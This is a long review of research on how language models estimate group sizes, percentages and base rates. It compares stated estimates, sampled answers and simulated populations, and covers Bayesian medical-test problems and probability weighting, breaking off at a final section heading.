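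Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log odds, so researchers usually replace them with values slightly inside the scale. But if the lower cut-off is 1%, a correct answer of 0.1% will be recorded as 1%, and the analysis will create the compression it is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore ask for decimals and set the cut-off well below the smallest group's percentage. They should also ask each question in a separate conversation, for the reason that the experiments with lines suggest. Medians of repeated answers are safer than averages.

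The choice of groups matters most. Obscure groups tend to be small, so the list should include obscure majorities and well-documented minorities. Otherwise, the effects of obscurity and size will be hard to separate. With OLMo, researchers could count how often each figure appears in the training text. Statistics published after a model's training ended are especially useful because the model can't have memorised them. It may have memorised an earlier year's figure, though, so surveys on new subjects would be more informative than changes in a familiar series.

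Each model should then answer the same questions with reasoning off and on, and with search off and on. Turning reasoning on tests whether the model has information that a quick answer leaves out, and turning search on lets it look up the figure. If compression comes from missing knowledge, it should shrink when the model reasons and nearly disappear when it finds the right figure.

### Comparing the errors with people's

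The test also needs people's answers to the same questions, in the same words. After fitting separate lines to people's and models' answers, researchers would check whether the remaining errors are correlated. They would need about 85 groups for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. With the 43 groups in YouGov's 2022 poll, the correlation would have to be above 0.4 for the same chance of detection. That poll is also a poor choice because its questions, the public's guesses and the true figures are all online, so models may have been trained on them.

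The residual errors of people and models can match for reasons other than inheritance. If an official figure is out of date, both will seem to miss it in the same direction. Both may also answer using the everyday sense of a word such as "obese" rather than its official definition. Researchers could reduce these problems by defining each group precisely and leaving out groups on which good sources disagree.

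### Asking for a group and everyone else

Another check, which requires no true figures, is to ask a model what percentage of adults belong to a group and, in a separate conversation, what percentage do not. Accurate answers add up to 100%. With a slope of 0.5 and a prior expectation of 30%, the answers for 1% and 99% would be 6% and 87%, a total of 93%. The last column of the table uses the values that fit YouGov's respondents.

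| True shares | Answers with slope 0.5, prior 30% | Total | Total with slope 0.24, prior 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | 6% and 87% | 93% | 105% |
| 10% and 90% | 18% and 66% | 84% | 106% |
| 30% and 70% | 30% and 50% | 80% | 106% |

The check works best on medium-sized groups and fails entirely when the prior is 50%, because the overestimate of the group then exactly offsets the underestimate of everyone else, and the total is 100% however strong the compression. Dividing the population into three or more groups solves this. With a slope of 0.5 and a prior of 50%, a model would estimate groups of 70%, 20% and 10% at 60%, 33% and 25%, which add up to about 119% before rounding. A total of 100% can also mislead because a model may recall that 1% of adults are Muslim and subtract that from 100% to get the share who are not.

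Existing results on this point are mixed. In the GPT-5.1 study, Yuan and colleagues report a squared error of 0.047 for pairs of opposite forecasts, which means the totals typically miss 100% by around 22 points. For sets of three or more outcomes, the squared error was 0.224. Overstating every small probability would make the error larger for longer sets, but so would random error, which builds up as more forecasts are added together. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether the totals were too high or too low, which can't be determined from squared errors.

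When the prompt contains the relevant facts, probabilities that should add up to 100% nearly do. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short records such as a pump's inspection log and asked each question separately. The totals were off by a median of two percentage points or less in every model. Most items had only two possibilities, so the totals could have been right even if the answers were pulled toward 50%. But Potash also compared the answers with exact ones, and on the synthetic items that stated every number, all seven models were almost exactly right.

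### What the results would mean

With search off, a slope near 1 between official and stated percentages would suggest that models recall the official figures. If the slope were lower for obscure groups and newly published figures but returned to nearly 1 with search on, that would suggest that models shrink their estimates toward the middle independently of human distortions. If the remaining errors matched people's even where the official figure is easy to find, that would suggest that models inherit those distortions.

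A model might also be given the official table and still write 9% for a group that makes up 1% of the population. None of the three views predicts this, and it would mean that the model had the right figure and distorted it while answering.

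## Whether stated percentages, sampled answers and simulated populations agree

Researchers dispute whether people believe the percentages they give or distort a more accurate impression when giving a number. The same question arises for language models. A model's stated estimate may differ from its sampled answers, and researchers can also have it invent a population and count the members. If the model has one internal figure for a group, the form of the question should explain any differences between the three results. If the form of the question can't explain them, the model may have no single figure to distort.

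### One share and three numbers

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of marijuana use among 16-year-olds. A researcher can ask a model for the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, or ask it whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, yes or no. If the model answers the yes-or-no question with a probability of 0.01 for "yes" and 0.03 for "no", with the rest going to other tokens, the implied share is 0.01/0.04, or 25%.

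Stated percentages, sampled answers and simulated populations can disagree even if the model's information is perfect. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 20% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. 10% smoke cigarettes, and 65% of smokers and 15% of nonsmokers have used marijuana. A model that knows these figures and always gives the most likely answer to a yes-or-no question would produce a different result with each method.

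| Method | What the model answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated estimate | The share itself | 20% |
| The same yes-or-no question 1,000 times | "No" every time | 0% |
| 1,000 invented 16-year-olds, 100 of them smokers | "Yes" for each smoker, "no" for everyone else | 10% |

The 0% comes from training that rewards correct answers, not from ignorance of the true rate. If the true answer is yes for 20% of 16-year-olds, someone who always guesses no is right 80% of the time, while someone who guesses yes for a random one in five is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Such training therefore pushes a model toward always giving the most likely answer. A group that makes up 49% of the population then gets 0%, and one that makes up 51% gets 100%. This moves estimates away from 50%, the opposite of compression.

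Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, has a similar effect. With two possible answers, sampling at temperature T divides their log odds by T, so the sampled answers have a slope of 1/T against the model's token probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves a probability of 20% unchanged. At 0.7, a common setting, the slope is 1.43 and 20% becomes 12%. At 0.2, the slope is 5 and 20% becomes 0.1%. A researcher who counts answers at a low temperature could conclude that a model exaggerates large groups when the temperature caused all of the exaggeration.

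The number of sampled answers also affects the estimate. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a method that asks for a single answer five times, so it can only produce multiples of 20%. If a model answered "Muslim" 1% of the time, about 95 of every 100 such tests would give a share of 0%. Even with 100 answers, the margin of error can be ten percentage points in either direction.

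One remedy is to ask each invented person for probabilities instead of a choice. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) does this and averages the results across people. It also tries having each person pick a single option. In the marijuana example, the smokers would give 65% and the others 15%, and averaging across everyone would bring the total back to 20%. So a disagreement between methods can show that a model lacks a single figure only if the researcher has first allowed for how each method turns such a figure into answers.

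### Choosing one answer or describing them all

A model's sampled answers can be much less varied than the distribution it states. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two with Llama 3.3 70B, using the destinations of flights from Indianapolis. The model gave only two different airports across 300 separate requests to name one destination, but it gave 35 in a single request to list destinations with their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely reduced the difference between the two distributions, so a low temperature wasn't the main cause. The model's token probabilities were probably concentrated on one or two airports.

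Chatbots usually describe a population more accurately when they state the whole distribution. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models predict the answers of groups of people, compared stated distributions with token probabilities in several instruction-tuned models. Stated distributions did better in every one, and token probabilities often scored far below zero. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion. It also describes a compromise in which the model writes 30 answers in a row, as though drawing 30 people at random. But in a 2025 comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, stated distributions were more accurate than both token probabilities and these sequences.

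Whether stated distributions do better depends on the purpose. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) tested Llama and OLMo models on American and German surveys. Stated distributions came closest to the spread of answers within subpopulations, but methods that made the model pick one answer were slightly better at predicting individuals' answers. This fits the marijuana arithmetic, since always giving the most likely answer gets the most individuals right but leaves out the less common answers in the population.

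### Tests against official statistics

Early work on models' survey answers found what looked like total compression. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter. Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while the great majority answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions. Much of this depended on the order of the options, because the models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A.

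To remove this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. The averages were close to an even split across the options, whatever the question. In the terms used for people, the slope was near zero. A model that always answers "A" would produce the same result, because it picks yes 100% of the time when yes comes first and 0% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 50%. Averaging cancels the preference for a letter but doesn't reveal any knowledge behind it, so the even split doesn't show that the models estimated that half the population had recently given birth.

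The models' evenly spread answers also explained why they had seemed to share the views of particular groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared to best represent whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers, regardless of how the models had been trained. Instruction tuning didn't change the general pattern, although the largest models' answers tended to be closer to the census after it.

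Plečko and colleagues ran a broader test in November 2025. They built 169 tasks from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, drug use, household finances, education and arrests. In 75 tasks, the model had to know how something varied with one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 combined two to five characteristics, such as marijuana use by age, sex and education. As in the older study, they read the probabilities the model assigned to lettered answers and averaged them over different answer orders.

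A score of 100 meant that the model's distribution was statistically indistinguishable from the real one. A score of 0 meant that it was no closer to the truth than a naive rule, which was either equal probabilities for all answers or, for yes-or-no outcomes, the majority answer every time. With D for the average distance from the true distribution, the score is

100 × (1 − D(model)/D(naive rule)),

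with negative values set to 0 and the better of the two rules as the comparison. If the true share is 20%, always answering no misses by 20 points. A model whose probabilities imply 10% or 30% then scores 50, and one that implies 0% or 40% scores 0. The score therefore says how wrong a model is but not whether its errors are compressed or exaggerated.

The best average score was 22 on the simpler tasks and 17 on the harder ones. Plečko and colleagues then repeated the harder tasks, asking directly for the probability and offering 22 choices (0%, 100% and bands of five percentage points in between). The table shows the reported average scores for both methods.

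| Model | Yes-or-no question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 17 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 27 |

Some models improved a great deal, though Llama 3 8B got worse. At least part of the original failure therefore came from the form of the question. The wording may also have contributed. Read literally, "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" means "Has any 16-year-old ever used marijuana?", and the answer is certainly yes.

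Even with better questions, the models were inaccurate. A rule that gave every subgroup the true overall average would have scored 46, and no model matched it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks but also fell short of the rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the rule starts from the true average and the models had to supply their own. Still, a model with roughly correct information about how diabetes or drug use varies between groups should be able to make up some of that disadvantage.

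Results across datasets suggest that recall matters a lot. Models did best on census figures, arrests, degrees and occupations. The agencies that collect data on the last three publish detailed tables, which the models may have learned. Few such tables exist for combinations of several characteristics. When Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, it scored 0 on all of them again.

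They also tried to teach two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the right proportions. They trained the models on 2,500 generated short stories about invented people whose ages, backgrounds and drug use matched a national survey. This barely changed the yes-or-no answers, but on the ten simpler drug tasks, Llama's stated estimates improved on six and Mistral's on three. If one internal figure had produced both kinds of answer, training that corrected it should have improved both. The results therefore suggest that there is no such single figure, though a strong tendency to give the most likely answer could have hidden an improvement in the yes-or-no results.

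### Flattened differences between groups

Simulated populations test whether a model gives the right answers to the right kinds of people, as well as whether it gets the overall shares right. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) compared models with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They described up to 687 kinds of person, each defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models included Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and some were also tested after extra training on German or Mexican survey answers.

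Only 7 of 164 combinations of model, question and method were more accurate than a baseline that gave every kind of person the same average distribution. The models' median accuracy was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the baseline scored between 0.85 and 0.92. The baseline had an advantage because it started from the true average, as in the study by Plečko and colleagues.

In 43 of 52 tests of models without the extra training, the simulated groups differed less from one another than real groups do. Da Silva and colleagues call this compression, but they mean smaller differences between groups' answers, not distorted estimates of the sizes of small and large groups. A model could understate these differences and still get the overall share of happy people exactly right.

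The models also failed to reproduce which groups differ most. When da Silva and colleagues checked whether the same pairs of groups were relatively similar or different in the simulation and the survey, the median correlation was only 0.06. Of the nine tests where models exaggerated the differences, all on religious attendance or trust, only one had a correlation above 0.1. A pull toward the national average would shrink differences without changing which groups differ most, so missing or wrong knowledge about the groups must explain much of the error. Whether a model appears to flatten or exaggerate differences can also depend on whether researchers use its token probabilities or its sampled answers.

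### Exaggerated parties and majorities

Models do use political party, but they exaggerate its effect. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans from a 2021 survey and had them answer 30 policy questions as those people. They then placed real and simulated respondents on a single ideological scale. In 26 of 27 models, the simulated Democrats and Republicans were further apart than the real ones. GPT-5 mini nearly doubled the distance, and the median model roughly tripled it.

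Shor and colleagues attribute this to partisan stereotypes, since the models relied heavily on party and made little accurate use of other characteristics. But choosing the most likely answer for each person would exaggerate the gap even if the model had accurate information. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are the same size. If the model is given only each person's party, its simulated support will be 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans, which turns a 30-point gap into a 100-point gap. Total simulated support will be 50%, close to the true 55%.

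A simulated poll can therefore be fairly accurate for the whole population but badly wrong for groups within it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error was 9 points for all respondents, but 11 for Democrats and 29 for Republicans. Every model in the study was less accurate about Republicans than about Democrats. The likeliest-answer rule can't easily explain that difference, so some of the error probably comes from an inaccurate representation of Republican opinion.

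The study's claim that models do much worse on rare kinds of people is less convincing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median error for Black Republicans, the smallest group in the table, was 27 points, slightly lower than for all Republicans. But it identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only half of the issues, compared with 80% for all Republicans.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave different answers when the same facts about a person came in a different order. Shor and colleagues shuffled the facts 100 times for a sample of 200 people. Across these orderings, simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Counting simulated answers was therefore a poor way to find any internal figure the model may have had for support for this policy.

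A model can also overestimate large groups when it sorts real people into categories. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) had models infer voters' race, religion or ethnic group from their names and regions, then added up the results across the voter rolls of India, Uganda, Nepal, Armenia, Chile and Costa Rica and compared the totals with the census. Where names are distinctive, the totals were very close. Gemini 3.0 Flash's figures for India's religions were off by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and its estimate for Armenia's Yezidi minority was 1.0%, against a true 1.2%.

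Where different groups share the same names, the models tended to overestimate the largest group. This again follows from choosing the likeliest answer for each voter. If a group makes up 60% of the population and half of all voters have names that reveal nothing, the likeliest answer for every voter in that half is the largest group. That half adds 50 percentage points to the group's estimated share and the other half adds 30, for a total of 80%.

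More reasoning sometimes made the problem worse. Dasanaike gave models the names of equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from four US states. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 mini classified 91% of them as White. Its accuracy was 73% with reasoning off and 33% with it on, so most of the names were informative, and the model disregarded that information when it reasoned more. Leaning toward the majority is reasonable when an American voter's name is uninformative, and the model could not have known that the sample was balanced.

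### Patients who look real one at a time

A simulation of psychiatric patients produced an error that looks like compression. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 to fill in a standard depression questionnaire for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Each model answered 30 times per combination in each of two formats, for a total of 28,800 responses. The instructions asked for statistically likely symptoms and referred to official sources. Of the simulated patients, 18.2% reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of American adults.

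With a prior expectation of 50%, a slope of about 0.6 would turn 7.5% into 18%. The same slope would turn a 1% rate of severe depression among adults into 6%, or roughly 860 cases in 14,400 responses. But one set of 14,400 model responses contained no severe cases and too many with moderate symptoms. No single compression curve can produce both results.

The 18.2% isn't an estimate for the country, because Keough used equal numbers of every combination, which made half the simulated patients transgender. The average scores are a fairer comparison because Keough calculated them without the transgender profiles. They were still 2.8 to 5.5 points too high for every group, on a scale where real adults average about 3. As for the missing severe cases, Keough warns against comparing the variety of the responses with that of real people. Repeating one short profile 30 times leaves out the differences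 in history and circumstances that make some people with the same profile much more ill than others.

Two of the four models also shrank the real gaps in depression scores between Black and White adults and between Hispanic and White adults, and the other two erased or reversed them. None of this was visible in individual responses. Among simulated patients with elevated scores, 97% satisfied a basic diagnostic rule about which symptoms must be present.

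### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Researchers can also test whether a model has a single internal figure for a share, even if they don't know the true one. By the law of total probability, the share in a whole population is the average of the shares in its subgroups, weighted by subgroup size. In the marijuana example, 10% × 65% plus 90% × 15% makes 20%. If a model states 65% and 15% for the subgroups but 30% for all 16-year-olds, its answers imply at least two figures for the same share.

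Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, applied this test to models' population estimates and found widespread inconsistency. Adding up the subgroup estimates also gave a more accurate total than asking for the total directly, a pattern they call a macro fallacy. This held across different ways of dividing the population and different estimation tasks. They conclude that models have knowledge about subgroups that they don't reliably use when asked about the total.

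Part of the improvement could come from errors cancelling out. If a model's estimates for ten equal subgroups are each off by about 10 points in unrelated directions, their average will typically be off by only about 3. The average can therefore be accurate even when the subgroup estimates are poor, which is compatible with the low subgroup scores that Plečko and colleagues found. But errors cancel only if the estimates are roughly centred on the truth, which means the model's answers contain information its direct estimate leaves out.

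A model can pass the test and still compress its estimates. Suppose it moves every estimate of marijuana use halfway toward 50%. Its estimate goes from 65% to 57.5% for the smokers, from 15% to 32.5% for the others, and from 20% to 35% for the total. If the model has the subgroup sizes right, the parts still add up, because 10% × 57.5% plus 90% × 32.5% is 35%. Moving the log odds halfway to zero instead would produce a small mismatch, with 33.3% for the total and 32.4% for the weighted sum. The inconsistencies that Wolf and colleagues found are therefore unlikely to come only from an even pull toward the middle.

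The best current models are much more consistent when the prompt contains the evidence. In the experiment that also checked whether opposite probabilities add up to 100%, Potash asked seven models about situations with a hidden cause, such as whether a news source with a given track record is careful or careless. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly and also gave the separate probabilities needed to calculate it. The direct and calculated probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

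Other models had larger gaps, and Potash used three wordings of the same questions to find out why. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them. The gaps for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro persisted across wordings and were typically 0.27 to 0.35 in log odds, or 7 to 9 percentage points near 50%. Their direction varied from item to item, which again doesn't fit one general distortion. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee consistency. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less consistent models used 4,400 to 7,200.

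Calculating the answer from its parts didn't always help. When Gemini's calculated and direct answers clearly disagreed, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer was more accurate on average. The advantage that *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* reports for adding up subgroups may depend on the model, or on whether the model is recalling facts about a population or reasoning from evidence it is given.

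### Which answer counts as the model's belief

For a chatbot, the stated percentage is the best measure of the three, because it answers the researcher's actual question and is closer to real populations in most direct comparisons. Counting yes-or-no answers mainly measures which answer is most likely according to the model, and a simulated population adds up many such choices. But for models without instruction tuning, *SimBench* uses token probabilities, which in these models are still predictions of what comes next in a text. Those probabilities reflect how often people write about something as well as how common it is.

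A stated estimate can misrepresent what the model has learned. Training may have led the model to give cautious estimates for sensitive groups or to favor round numbers, and Buckmann and colleagues sometimes got better figures from a model's hidden states than from its written answers. To count as a belief, an estimate should also stay stable when the question is reworded, fit with the model's estimates for subgroups, and help predict its other answers once the researcher has allowed for temperature and the model's tendency to choose the most likely option. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 come close to meeting the first two standards when the evidence is in the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' findings suggest that models fall short of them when they have to recall the population from training.

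Whether a model has a settled estimate of a group's size probably depends on the group. If it writes that 1% of American adults are Muslim however the researcher words the question, we can reasonably call that its belief, even if 5% of the Americans it simulates are Muslim. For marijuana use among 16-year-olds of a particular sex, race and level of education, the model may construct a figure only when asked, and the figure may vary with the question.

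## Whether models give due weight to base rates and small probabilities they are told

A model that has no settled figure for a group can still use one that the user supplies. For example, a prompt might state that 1% of people have a disease, describe a test for it, and ask how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Poor recall of the base rate can't explain a wrong answer, because the prompt states it.

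People often neglect the base rate in such problems, and early tests suggested that language models were no better. *BASIL* (2025) summarizes that work as showing that models struggle with Bayesian reasoning, and cites one study in which they departed further from Bayes' rule than people did. Strong models no longer neglect the base rate when a problem states every number plainly. Smaller models can still be far off, mostly when they answer without writing out their steps.

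### One test at three base rates

The disease test described earlier flags 90% of people who have the disease (its hit rate) and 10% of people who don't (its false-positive rate). At a base rate of 1%, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of being ill. At a base rate of 10%, 900 ill and 900 healthy people in a population of 10,000 test positive, so the chance is 50%. At a base rate of 30%, 2,700 ill and 700 healthy people test positive, so the chance is 79.4%.

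In log odds, the positive test adds the same amount each time, log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. With a for the answer, b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-positive rate, the answers follow a straight line:

log(a/(1−a)) = s × log(b/(1−b)) + log(h/f)

The slope s is the weight on the base rate. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1, and ignoring the base rate gives a slope of 0. The intercept is the answer in log odds when the base rate is 50%. The table shows what several ways of answering would produce.

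| Way of answering | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 8.3% | 50% | 79.4% | 1 | 2.20 |
| Base rate gets half its weight | 47% | 75% | 85% | 0.5 | 2.20 |
| Base rate ignored | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 | 2.20 |
| Correct answer pulled halfway to 50% | 23% | 50% | 66% | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Test ignored, base rate repeated | 1% | 10% | 30% | 1 | 0 |

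Researchers need the intercept or the average error as well as the slope. Base-rate neglect and compression of the final answer can both produce a slope of 0.5, but their intercepts differ because neglect gives the evidence full weight and pushes every answer toward 90%, while compression weakens both the evidence and the base rate. A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee a good answer, since someone who ignores the test and repeats the base rate also has a slope of 1.

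### Exact answers to new problems

The most recent study is Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang wrote 20 new scenarios that avoided the wording of classic problems and combined each with two tests, making 40 items. One test had the 90% hit rate and 10% false-positive rate used above, and the other had rates of 80% and 5%. Each item had versions with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. Half the prompts gave probabilities, and half gave natural frequencies, here counts out of 10,000 cases. People usually do better with natural frequencies, which also leave less to calculate.

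The models, which had no tools or web search, included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort, the open model gpt-oss-120b, and the small open model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. In preliminary trials, each model gave 48 single answers, all within one percentage point of the correct value. Jhang had planned to test whether the slopes were below 1 and whether natural frequencies would raise them, but dropped both as formal hypotheses because the models had so little room to improve.

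The main experiment gave the same result. When Jhang asked for a single answer, every model had a slope of 1.00 with either wording. The table shows the average errors for the probability wording, and the results when Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them.

| Model | Error of single answer (points) | Error of five weighted estimates (points) | Slope of five weighted estimates |
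|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.002 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.002 | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.003 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.022 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The errors in single answers are negligible. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average error of 0.0018 points, exactly what rounding the six correct answers to two decimals would produce. These models gave a stated base rate of 1% its full weight, with no sign of neglect or a pull toward the middle.

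Asking a person for several estimates can improve their guess because some of the errors cancel out. It doesn't help when a problem has one calculable answer, and it can lead a model to report uncertainty where there is none. GPT-6.1 Sol put all its weight on one number in each of its 240 answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spread its estimates out, with a typical standard deviation of 6.6 points, which slightly compressed its averages, giving a slope of 0.94. Changing a correct 8.3% to 10% and leaving the other answers exact would produce about the same slope. The model could evidently calculate the right answer, so the compression came from the form of the question.

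In the preliminary trials, weighting Sonnet's five estimates reduced the error of their average from 5.9 points to 0.9.

### Large errors without written working

Jhang's prompts only required the answer to be on the last line, so Qwen3-8B could write out calculations first. This may explain how a small model with its reasoning mode off scored almost perfectly. In a later experiment, Jhang put the same kind of information into short stories and asked for an estimate in a fixed format. On eight such problems, averaged over five answer scales, Qwen3-8B missed by 26 points. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 120B missed by 24, GPT-4o mini by 16 and Gemma 4 26B by 11, all without a reasoning mode. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b missed by less than 0.1.

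The stories and the answer format changed together, so either could have caused the errors. A further experiment with Qwen3-8B, Gemma, Nemotron and Spark X2.6 separated the two better by varying only what the prompt asked the model to produce. Direct answers were off by 5.1 points on average. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8 points. Asking for several unweighted estimates raised it to 7.8, and asking for several weighted ones raised it to 10.5.

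When Jhang averaged the estimates from the weighted condition both with and without their weights, the error changed by only about 0.05 points. Being asked for weights, rather than the weighting itself, must have made the models' estimates worse.

Large errors of this kind aren't necessarily base-rate neglect. On the story problems with a scale from 0 to 100, 44% of Qwen3-8B's answers were within 0.75 points of one of the three percentages in the story. Jhang's count doesn't separate answers that repeat the hit rate, and so neglect the base rate, from those that repeat the base rate, and so neglect the test. It also includes repeats of the false-positive rate, and some matches could be coincidences. Still, it suggests that the model often repeated a number from the story instead of shifting its answers toward a typical proportion.

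Difficulty with the answer format also adds to the errors. When Jhang asked the same four models to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, their average error rose by about 7 points when the prompt used percentages and about 8 when it used natural frequencies. The base rate and the evidence were unchanged, so the extra error must have come from expressing the answer. People may make a similar error in surveys when they turn an impression into a percentage, though the models' difficulty here is more likely to be the unfamiliar conversion.

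### Classic problems and pooled scores

Older studies found more mixed results, partly because they used older models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 16 questions from psychology, and collected 100 answers to each question from each model. They took their base-rate question from a 1973 paper by Kahneman and Tversky. That paper's best-known problem describes a man drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers. Readers tend to judge his profession from the description and ignore how many of each are in the group.

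GPT-4 gave the rational answer all 100 times, Gemini 1.5 Pro most of the time, and Claude 3 Opus never. Some of Claude's answers didn't match the typical human error, so its failure doesn't look like simple imitation of people.

The models may have memorised this problem, which textbooks have repeated for fifty years, usually with an explanation of what people get wrong. A model that had memorised it could give the accepted answer without being able to solve a new problem, so a correct answer to the 1973 question is weak evidence of that ability. Claude 3 Opus's wrong answer is more informative, because the explanation was probably in its training text.

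Jhang's new scenarios guard better against memorisation, though they can't rule it out entirely. The models have surely seen hundreds of medical-test problems and learned how to solve them. But a model that correctly applies a learned procedure to new numbers is giving the base rate its due weight, as a statistics student does.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on 30,000 questions covering base rates, anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. Each question came in two versions, one with something that might bias the answer and one without. On average, the biasing version moved the answers by 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini, 7.7 for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen. These averages combine all four biases, so a model could have handled base rates perfectly and been misled only by anchors. The accuracy score for these four biases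 also counts whether an answer matches the one given to the neutral version, and an answer can match without following Bayes' rule.

Huang and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Prompts that warned against relying on mental shortcuts lowered accuracy on these questions by 4.4 points. Altering the internal activations of Llama and Qwen worked better, reducing the share of biased answers by 26 to 32% across the whole benchmark. However, correcting the judgment biases this way lowered Qwen's scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may pick up reasoning shortcuts from human writing, but their experiments locate a bias inside the network without showing where it came from.

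### Weighting a probability in a choice

Researchers have also looked for overweighted small probabilities in the gambles that models choose. Prospect theory separates the value of an outcome from the weight of its probability. In a common version, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^σ, and a stated probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

This formula resembles the rescaling formula, but its γ is not exactly the slope in log odds. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. When γ is well above 1, small probabilities get too little weight. With γ = 0.685, an estimate from an earlier study of people, 1% gets a weight of 4.1%, 10% gets 17%, 50% gets 45% and 90% gets 77%.

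Someone might pay $40 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000. Giving that chance a weight of 4.1% would explain the purchase, because it makes the ticket worth about $41 if the buyer values money in proportion to its amount. The researcher works out this weight from the purchase, and it is not the buyer's estimate of the chance of winning.

The researcher also has to make assumptions about how the buyer values money. Someone who doesn't distort probability (γ = 1) would pay $40 for the same ticket if σ were about 1.43, meaning that the value they place on a prize grows faster than its dollar amount. Researchers need many gambles with different prizes and probabilities to distinguish the two explanations, and even then the estimate of γ depends on the rest of the formula.

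Bini and colleagues included a pair of questions that test for probability weighting. In the original problems, most people prefer a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, but prefer a certain loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Both choices make sense if people give 0.1% too much weight. None of the four large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) showed this pattern in any of its 100 answers. GPT-4 chose rationally 92% of the time and Llama 28%, while Claude and Gemini always chose combinations that were neither rational nor typical of people.

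This is an exception to the study's general pattern. Larger and newer models were more often rational on questions about beliefs but more often human-like on questions about preferences, which included loss aversion, impatience and probability weighting. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. A model can therefore handle a base rate correctly and still choose between gambles the way people do. Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models learn statistical truths better, and that training on human feedback makes their preferences resemble people's.

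Bini and colleagues also gave the models a summary of prospect theory, including the overweighting of small probabilities, and told them to avoid these mistakes. On three questions about gambles, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. The researchers suggest that the long summary may simply have distracted the models. But the description of human errors might also have prompted the models to reproduce them, which would mean they had learned the human pattern in training even if they don't always show it.

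### Fitted curves that don't hold still

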